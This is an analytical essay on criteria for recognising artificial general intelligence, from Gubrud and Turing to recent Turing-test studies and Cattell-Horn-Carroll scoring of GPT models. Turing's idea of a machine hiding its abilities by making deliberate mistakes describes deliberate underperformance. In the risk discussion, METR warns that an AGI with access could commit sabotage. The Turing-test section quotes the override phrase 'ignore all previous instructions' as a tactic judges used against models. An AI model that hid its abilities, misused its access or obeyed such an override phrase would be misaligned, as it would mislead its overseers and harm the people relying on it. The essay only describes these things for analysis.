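# How to recognise a new general intelligence built by and with humans

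## What has to be recognised, and what a criterion must do

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). ARC Prize, the foundation behind one of the most cited tests of such models, published its own results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and declined there to call the model AGI.

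General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program that beats every human player lacks it because the program can only play chess. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a built system that has general intelligence under a stated definition. A criterion for AGI is a stated condition that someone offers as showing general intelligence, together with a way to observe whether a system meets it. Researchers and companies have proposed criteria that require a system to behave like a human, match people across the range of mental abilities, learn new tasks as efficiently as people do, or perform people's jobs.

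### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each would feel pressure to rearm before the other. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests AI systems, reproduces his definition. An AGI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It could copy the brain but did not have to, and it did not have to be conscious, as long as it could replace a person in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

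The name in its present use has a separate origin. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Legg, now at Google DeepMind, is a co-author of Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. The preface to the book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), says the phrase was chosen to name a body of work that had no name.

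The name "artificial general intelligence" implied a criticism of other AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess of IBM's Deep Blue, and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the name as an insult to everyone else's research. She points out that some of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later helped the field advance.

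These two origins point towards different tests. Under Gubrud's definition, an observer would check whether the system can replace the people in factories and command posts. Under the definition in the 2007 book, the system must be able to learn to solve problems its makers did not know about when they created it, and an observer can check that only with problems the makers did not foresee. The founders did not settle the definition later either. In their introduction to a volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel list the precise definition of AGI among the things the field has to study.

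### Whether there is any such thing

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and she called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can interfere with each other. Young children's minds change fast, which helps them learn quickly and flexibly but makes them bad at long-term planning. She expects similar limits in machines.

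The term's own promoters concede some of this. Pennachin and Goertzel write in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, that human intelligence is "not all that general". Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, presumably because evolution equipped them for social situations. Goertzel also holds that no real intelligence will be totally general, but that some can be more general than others.

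Gopnik's objection is therefore strong against absolute generality but weaker against generality as a matter of degree, which is all the definition above requires. It still leaves a problem for measurement. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to a common factor, *g*, though others dispute that explanation. Even if *g* is real, it describes how abilities correlate among people, whose brains are built alike. Machines may not show the same pattern, so a machine's excellent result in one area is a poor reason to assume it is competent in another.

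### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived tend to mix up what the term means, what evidence would show that it applies to a given system, and who is entitled to say so.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR cites, defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet one definition and fail the other. If its makers trained it on enormous amounts of data for every common occupation, it might do most paid work but still learn slowly. A system that learned very quickly but had not yet studied any trade would meet only ARC Prize's definition.

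In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) shows how much the verdict on a system depends on the definition used. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it could not be assessed without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are provisional and dated, but the disagreement between the families does not depend on those limitations.

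We can ask whether there is enough evidence of general intelligence only after we have defined it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. More results could answer him, but not someone who rejects his definition. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4, they and their critics largely agreed about what the model did, as Aguilera Briones notes, but disagreed about whether it counted.

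An interested party can be right that AGI has arrived, but its word alone is weak evidence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the statement a takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Such declarations are even weaker evidence while the term is loosely defined. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before Astra's release.

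### Made with humans, and possibly unlike them

Present systems are co-created, that is, made jointly, and the word has three senses that are easy to confuse.

Humans may build a system with the help of earlier AI systems. According to Fried, OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

Human text and feedback may also shape a system. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities partly to pre-training and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, developers fit a network to very large collections of text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of its outputs over others, often based on human ratings. A system made this way has absorbed much of what people had already worked out.

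In the remaining sense, the worker is people and a machine together, producing a result that neither might have produced alone. Fried mentions that Astra "helped improve" a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. That phrase does not show how much of the intelligence in the result was Astra's.

All three senses tie the machine to people, but it may still be a new form of intelligence because it reaches human results by different means. ARC Prize's test puts a player into a small game without instructions. The people who tried it had no scratch pad, while Astra kept notes between moves and invented an algebraic shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for an ordered series of changes. Machines also take in information differently. People read by eye or touch, whereas language models receive text directly as coded fragments, and some AI systems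 have senses that no human has, such as the laser ranging that Burnell and colleagues cite.

One approach is to assess what a system accomplishes and ignore how it does so. This is sensible, since a test that demanded human methods would fail a capable machine merely for being different. But examiners trust a short exam because they know, from experience with other people, roughly what else a person who passes it can do. When a machine passes by other means, someone has to establish anew what passing shows about its other abilities.

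### What passing or failing can show

A necessary condition is one that every AGI meets, so a system that fails it is not an AGI, though a system that passes may not be one either. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and argue that a system which lags behind people in even one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. ARC Prize likewise says that a future AGI should be able to solve its test, but that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

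Anything that meets a sufficient condition for AGI is an AGI, though an AGI might also fail to meet it. Pennachin and Goertzel classify the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, as a sufficient condition. They think it unreasonable to expect a program without a body to talk like a human about having the flu, and note that people would do badly at imitating a pocket calculator. Some theorists deny that passing the test is sufficient.

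Most real evidence is neither. It is defeasible, which means that it makes general intelligence more likely but that a later finding can cancel it. The strength of such evidence depends on a ratio:

P(pass | the system is general) ÷ P(pass | the system is not general)

Suppose, for illustration, that a general system would pass some exam 95% of the time and a non-general one 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of generality by 19. If it then emerges that the questions were in the training text, so that a non-general system would pass 80% of the time, the same pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.2 and is almost no evidence of generality. Passing is a necessary condition for generality if every general system would pass, and a sufficient condition if no non-general system would. Few practical tests come close to either, so a criterion has to come with an account of what findings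 would undermine it.

How much evidence to demand depends on the harm a wrong verdict could do. If a firm wrongly concludes that a system is an AGI (a false positive), it might give the system a months-long project and discover halfway through that the system cannot plan. If an operator mistakes an AGI for a limited tool (a false negative), it might let the system run a major corporate function without safeguards. METR warns that an AGI in that position could misuse its access for sabotage if its aims departed from human intent. METR adds that systems short of AGI may pose the same risks to a lesser degree, so correctly concluding that a system is not an AGI does not show that it is safe.

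If p is the probability that a system is an AGI, F the loss from a false positive and N the loss from a false negative, then treating the system as an AGI has the lower expected loss when p exceeds F/(F + N). If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, that threshold is 10%. An investor deciding on a price and a regulator deciding on safeguards may face different losses, so they could reasonably act on different verdicts from the same test result.

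### The vocabulary of testing

A headline that reports "Astra's" score on a test may not make clear what was tested. The *model* is the trained network alone. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies its inputs, memory and tools during a task. The *system* is the model with its harness and tools, as someone tests or uses it. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In one, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and its best score was 99.9%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both.

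A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it, which leaves out the people who gave up. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. "Human-level" therefore means something different under each baseline. The people and the machine must also be tested under the same conditions. If only the machine may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer compares their memory.

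Finally, a *held-out test* is one whose items the testers have kept from the system and its builders. It guards against the problem of the leaked exam in the example above, but only while the items stay private. Burnell and colleagues note that many of the best existing tests are fully public, which is one reason they judge current tests inadequate for measuring what AI systems can do.

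## Behaviour as evidence of intelligence

People judge each other's intelligence mostly by what they say and do. Under the oldest criterion for machine intelligence, people who cannot tell a machine from a human in conversation have as much reason to call the machine intelligent as they have to call the human intelligent.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, began his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it required definitions of "machine" and "think". If he had taken them from ordinary usage, the answer would have depended on something like an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a game that has an observable result.

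In the first version of Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later researchers mostly use a simpler version, in which a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Typing hides looks and voices, but the interrogator can still ask about almost any subject, and so should soon identify a machine with only one skill.

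To succeed in Turing's imitation game, a machine sometimes has to hide an ability. Turing expected interrogators to ask arithmetic questions, because computers are faster and more accurate at arithmetic than people, and he said that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. He also conceded that a machine might think so differently from us that it would play badly. He thought this worry would not matter if a machine played well, but he did not take a bad performance to show that a machine cannot think.

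The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* discusses only whether machines can think, and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title. The paper is not about general intelligence. Turing did predict that by about the year 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the human from the machine after five minutes of questioning.

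### GPT-4.5 in a three-party test

Language models have now met the forecast, though not by 2000. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test in which the best-prompted version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Each judge talked to one partner at a time, and so had to compare that partner with a general idea of how people talk.

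The same researchers then ran the harder three-party version and reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four of them as judge. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

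Jones and Bergen tested three large language models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. All the language models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and some facts that real participants would know, such as the pay. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a "persona" prompt to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The test software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

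The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. At 50%, judges do no better than guessing.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
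| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human over the real person significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa with the persona achieved this only among the Prolific workers, while the undergraduates could not reliably tell it from a person. Without the persona, both models fell significantly below 50% among the undergraduates. The judges picked out the human in about three-quarters of the games against ELIZA, which suggests that they were not guessing throughout.

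Turing's forecast, that judges would identify the human in no more than 70% of games, was a weaker standard than the one Jones and Bergen used. LLaMa and GPT-4.5 met it even without the persona, with judges identifying the human in 62% and 64% of games respectively. ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s, nearly met it among the Prolific workers, who identified the human in 73% of its games. Turing's forecast is therefore not a demanding test of intelligence.

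### What the judges went by

The judges rarely tested what people ordinarily call intelligence. Jones and Bergen classified the judges' tactics and found small talk in 61% of games, questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Two rarer tactics worked best. Some judges said something bizarre to see how their partner would react, and others typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model drop its role.

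Ignorance was one of the most reliable signs of a human. Judges who decided a partner was human because it did not know something any AI should know tended to be right. The persona prompt used the same cue by telling the model that it lacked expansive knowledge of the world and should not pretend otherwise. GPT-4.5 succeeded twice as often with this prompt as without it, although its abilities were the same.

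The results for GPT-4o also count against using the test to measure intelligence, because the scores do not track competence across many kinds of task. Judges picked GPT-4o and ELIZA as the human about equally often, although only GPT-4o can write programs and summarise books. Some picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

Jones and Bergen accept much of this and conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness directly and intelligence only indirectly. They argue that a model may fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed on superficial tricks alone, because in a three-party game it has to seem more human than an actual person. That argument would be stronger if the judges had compared the substance of what the machine and the person said. A judge who goes by tone and typing errors can prefer the machine simply because it sounds more convincing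 than a stranger who also has only a few minutes to talk.

The result is better evidence about a narrower question, whether a machine can stand in for a person in a short text conversation without being noticed. That matters for fraud and for some jobs. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges and payment for correct verdicts, which might make the test more demanding. But even a perfect judge would face a problem unrelated to gullibility.

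### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block set out that problem in 1981, in a paper titled "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He first repaired Turing's criterion so that it no longer depended on whom a machine happened to fool. On the repaired version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He then argued that even this capacity is not enough:

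1. A typed conversation of limited length can take only a finite number of forms, because there are only so many characters and so much time to type them.
2. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A machine with that list could pass. At each turn it would find a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and send the next line.
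4. This machine has no intelligence. It matches text and copies it out, and the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A defender of the behavioural criterion could avoid this conclusion by calling the machine intelligent, but that is hard to believe because the machine only finds a line and sends it at each turn.

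The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that no such machine could exist. A rough calculation shows why. English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so a judge might plausibly send any of about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, different 50-letter messages. The table needs an entry for every sequence of messages the judge might send, so four messages require about 2²⁰⁰ entries, or 10⁶⁰, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Each further message multiplies the size of the table by about 10¹⁵. A machine that holds a long conversation must therefore work out its replies in some more compact way.

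Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, called this reply true but "beside the point" in the Daily Nous discussion. The example shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, and Maudlin thinks this settles the conceptual question, however large the system would have to be.

Maudlin and Shieber are answering different questions. Maudlin is right that the size of a counterexample is irrelevant if intelligence is defined as the capacity for sensible replies, because a single possible counterexample refutes a definition. But if sensible replies are only evidence of intelligence, their weight depends on how likely an unintelligent system would be to produce them in the actual world. The probability that a lookup table did so in a long conversation is effectively zero, so Shieber's calculation rules out one rival explanation.

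Limiting a system's size does not rule out every unintelligent system that behaves well. Between Block's table and a human mind, there may be systems that store a great deal and generalise a little, and these might converse well without being generally competent. Maudlin thinks language models are a real case. He writes that they prove an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs need not be larger than the visible universe. But they prove this only if they are in fact unintelligent, which the two sides dispute.

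### The argument that current models already qualify

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an invited comment in *Nature*, argues that it does. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. They start from a common informal definition, that a system with general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They add that no sharp line separates systems that meet this definition from those that do not, though there are clear cases on both sides, such as people and pocket calculators.

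Their argument is easiest to follow as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. They assume that humans have general intelligence. We infer this from other people's conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is conclusive, but the results accumulate. They argue that language models now produce the same kinds of results, so we should draw the same conclusion about them unless we can give a reason for treating them differently.

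Chen and colleagues sort the results into tiers of increasing difficulty, which Johnson describes in an article for their university. A system at the *Turing-test* tier can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the *expert* tier it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and does competent creative and practical work. At the *superhuman* tier it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because we credit people with general intelligence even though very few reach that tier.

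They also set aside four things that people often demand of an AGI. It need not be perfect or master every subject, because no person meets either standard. It also need not work the way a human brain does or outdo humans altogether. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Eddy Keming Chen told Johnson.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the authors move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable. This is harmless if "AGI" means any built system with general intelligence. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as doing most paid work better than people, and nothing in the tiers shows that models can do this, so the conclusion does not establish AGI in that sense.

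### Definition or evidence

The most common complaint about the Nature argument is that it treats intelligent behaviour as if it were intelligence. Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that it begs the question. He says it should separate what it would be for an AI to have intelligence from how anyone could find out that it does. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing's day.

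According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other mental states and behaviour. A functionalist can agree with Block about the lookup table, because the table's inner states are organised nothing like a thinker's. Block's example refutes a form of behaviourism that considers only inputs and outputs. So if the paper's argument does rely on functionalism, that alone does not expose it to Block's objection.

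Their text supports both readings. The opening definition covers only what a system can do. If "can do" just means producing the right output, the lookup table satisfies the definition, and Maudlin's criticism of it succeeds. But when they write that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates, they are treating behaviour as a sign of something else, since nobody needs to accumulate evidence for what they can observe directly. The argument still works if they drop the definition and keep the inference from behaviour to intelligence, but they then need the further premise that a system without general intelligence would be unlikely to do so well across so many fields.

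### Rival explanations of the same performance

Several critics deny that premise. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable cases. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and intelligence is the only explanation we have. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by statistical optimisation, which makes them good at predicting the next fragment of text. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without adding intelligence. He says that establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

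No computer, however capable, could supply that evidence, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but under his condition we could recognise an AGI only while we did not know how it worked. His argument requires that explaining behaviour by mechanism rules out explaining it by intelligence. We do not assume this about people. If neuroscientists one day traced every step by which a mathematician's brain produced a proof, we would still call her intelligent, because they would have explained her intelligence.

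The known principle also leaves out most of what we want to explain. Training rewards a network for good predictions but does not specify how it makes them. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. A contributor to the philosophers' discussion in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) mentions one procedure that researchers have found inside these networks. Components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment of text and raise the probability of whatever followed it, which helps a model continue a pattern it has not met before. The contributor is less confident than Chen and colleagues that current models match humans, but thinks such findings make it strained to say that the models merely fill gaps between examples they have seen.

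Maudlin gives another reason for treating machines and people differently. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough, though the fruit looks the same as before. Likewise, we know that a person's good unaided answers came from a normal human brain, and that a language model's came from a system that a large team of engineers built to produce such answers. Maudlin denies that treating the two differently is bias and calls it a proper use of all the relevant information. He would find the inference from behaviour more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

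Chen and colleagues remark that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide. This is justified because the same answers raise the odds of general intelligence more for a person than for a machine. A machine trained on an enormous quantity of human writing might pass doctoral examinations in several subjects without general competence, which a person could hardly do.

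Maudlin then makes a stronger claim than his analogy supports. Another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him that a system very unlike a human was intelligent. He replied that output alone could not, and cited the lookup table as proof. But the shopper in his analogy could still find out what she had bought by cutting the fruit open, tasting it or planting the seeds. A machine's origin is a reason to demand more varied evidence, including evidence about its workings, but we cannot predict from its origin alone what that evidence will show.

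### Approximation and novelty

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered the comment with a letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, and a longer essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The essay argues that the original standard for AGI was flexible competence in new situations, and that the comment replaces it with high scores on known tests. Developers can train a model on the tests themselves or on very similar material, so a good score may not carry over to real conditions that differ only slightly.

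They also criticise the Turing test, pointing out that people have wrongly claimed before that programs passed it. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a boy and exploited conversational cues and inexpert judges. This weakens the Nature argument only a little, because that argument places the Turing test in the lowest of its three tiers. The argument relies mostly on the expert tier, where the charge of training to the test matters.

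A deeper objection is that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did so with pictures they had never seen. Few people would conclude from this that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same ratings. But when the evidence was mixed or thin, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, whereas the models tended to classify the source confidently.

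This shows that agreement on a final answer can hide an important difference. The difference still appeared in behaviour when the researchers looked beyond the ratings to how the raters handled uncertainty. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, describes another difference visible in behaviour. He reports on his blog that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, and he attributes this to their having learned from written opinions, which omit the unwritten grounds on which judges often decide. In both cases, researchers found the limits of a behavioural result by collecting better behavioural evidence. Chen and colleagues also base their argument on performance in many tasks, whereas the pigeons performed one narrow task.

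An AI system that succeeds at a broad range of tasks can still have gaps that a person with the same successes would not. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that current AI systems may answer a question perfectly and then struggle when someone rewords it. The order of the tiers assumes the human pattern, in which an olympiad medallist can also handle ordinary reasoning, but a model that succeeds at the expert tier may still fail at lower ones.

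New mathematics looks like the best answer to the charge that models only recombine existing work, since nobody can have trained a model on a solution that did not exist. The dispute in early 2026 was about problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models had correctly proved some of them, but say that the models did so by searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. A paper by researchers who used AI on these problems, quoted by a contributor to Leiter Reports, partly supports this objection. It reports that four earlier AI-assisted solutions were already in the published literature, and the researchers thought that the right expert could easily have answered any of the open questions they had settled.

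Their caution applies to those proofs, not to every later one. A result that needed a new method would answer it, and mathematicians can check for that case by case. Recombining known techniques is not a sign that intelligence is absent, since much human research consists of it. To make their case, Quattrociocchi and colleagues have to show that models fail on tasks that differ from their training data and that competent people would succeed at. They say that current systems are brittle in this way, lack persistent goals and perform poorly on long tasks. These claims are about the models available when they wrote, so researchers have to test them again on each new system.

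### What general intelligence can do without

To make their case in Nature, Chen and colleagues also have to show that intelligence does not require the things models lack. They argue that a body is unnecessary, because we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and because the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. They concede that present models do not form independent goals, and that even agents that write software on their own usually start only when a user gives them a task. But they compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers every question correctly and speaks only when asked, and say that such an oracle would be intelligent.

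Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objects that these examples support a weaker conclusion than the one claimed. The oracle may be intelligent, but *general* intelligence plausibly includes carrying knowledge from one field to another, forming new goals when a situation changes and pursuing them adaptively. If general intelligence is defined by tasks, observation can settle part of this disagreement. Planning a long project involves choosing intermediate goals and revising them when something goes wrong. This is an important human ability, and a system that answers questions well may still lack it. A system that can do it after a single instruction has the relevant competence, even if it never starts a project unasked.

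A similar argument applies to factual errors. Language models sometimes invent facts, but people also have false memories and cognitive biases, are often confident when they are wrong, and still count as intelligent. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher, replies that the two kinds of error differ, because a model errs by picking the wrong statistical correlate and can make mistakes no human would. One commenter suggests a way to measure one such difference. A philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is thin, and one could compare her estimates with the errors she makes. The commenter expects a model to do much worse on this test. An occasional error does not disqualify a system, but a system that could not tell when it lacked the knowledge it needed would be less competent at almost any unfamiliar task.

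The paper answers the complaint that models have no picture of the world behind their words by saying that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, also at Daily Nous, says this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, which the paper does not discuss. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that his replies convince Chinese speakers outside the room that he knows the language, yet he understands none of what he writes. If general intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense, the paper needs to answer Searle's argument. If it requires only competence across many kinds of task, the thought experiment would show at most that a system can be competent without understanding, and the paper's conclusion could still be true.

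Daniel Story, in the same discussion, finds an inconsistency in what the authors exclude. They define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require abilities such as motor control, which humans have and language models do not. Their definition allows exceptions by requiring only "almost all" of these tasks, but does not specify which ones can be left out. If guiding a hand around an obstacle is a cognitive task, models that only read and write lack part of what the definition covers. If it is not, the authors need a reason for excluding it that does not depend on what machines can already do.

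## Matching the range of human abilities

Defining general intelligence by the cognitive tasks people can do requires a list of those tasks and a rule for judging machines that fail some of them. Psychologists have been sorting human abilities into kinds for over a century, and AI researchers have started to borrow their lists. The resulting criterion is that a system has general intelligence if it matches people in every major area of human cognition.

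### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early framework of this sort, Levels of AGI, in 2023. Levels of AGI separates performance from generality, which the word "intelligent" combines. Performance is how well a system does a task, graded by human percentiles, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. A chess program has superhuman performance but almost no generality, while a chatbot that does a thousand things like a beginner has high generality but low performance. Burnell and colleagues, who built on this work at Google DeepMind, describe the levels as stages on the way to general intelligence, which requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general.

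Using two scales makes it harder to mistake one impressive result for progress in everything. But the scales alone do not determine which tasks count towards generality, and Burnell and colleagues say it remained unclear how to measure the distance between AI systems and people.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which psychologists now base almost all major clinical intelligence tests. The theory comes from factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at mentally rotating shapes also tend to be good at mazes, but are no better than others at spelling, the two spatial tests probably draw on a shared ability.

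The theory has three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which items go together, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as visual processing, are in the middle, and the general factor *g* is at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite published challenges to it.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score a system on ten domains worth 10% each, and divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. A total of 100% means AGI. An examiner sets tasks for every ability and judges whether the system can do them. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, deciding whether two made-up words rhyme, or recalling an address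 mentioned earlier in the day. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
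| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, where a vast body of training text helps most, but only 28 of the 70 points (40%) in the other domains. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, meaning it could not learn something one day and remember it the next. In memory retrieval, it produced ideas and names fluently but got no points for avoiding invented facts. One sample question used to test for invented facts is about a South African campaign that Napoleon never fought.

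DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described similar shortcomings in February 2026, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). One of his company's models had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models still made elementary mistakes in mathematics. He also said developers release models "kind of frozen", so they do not keep learning from experience.

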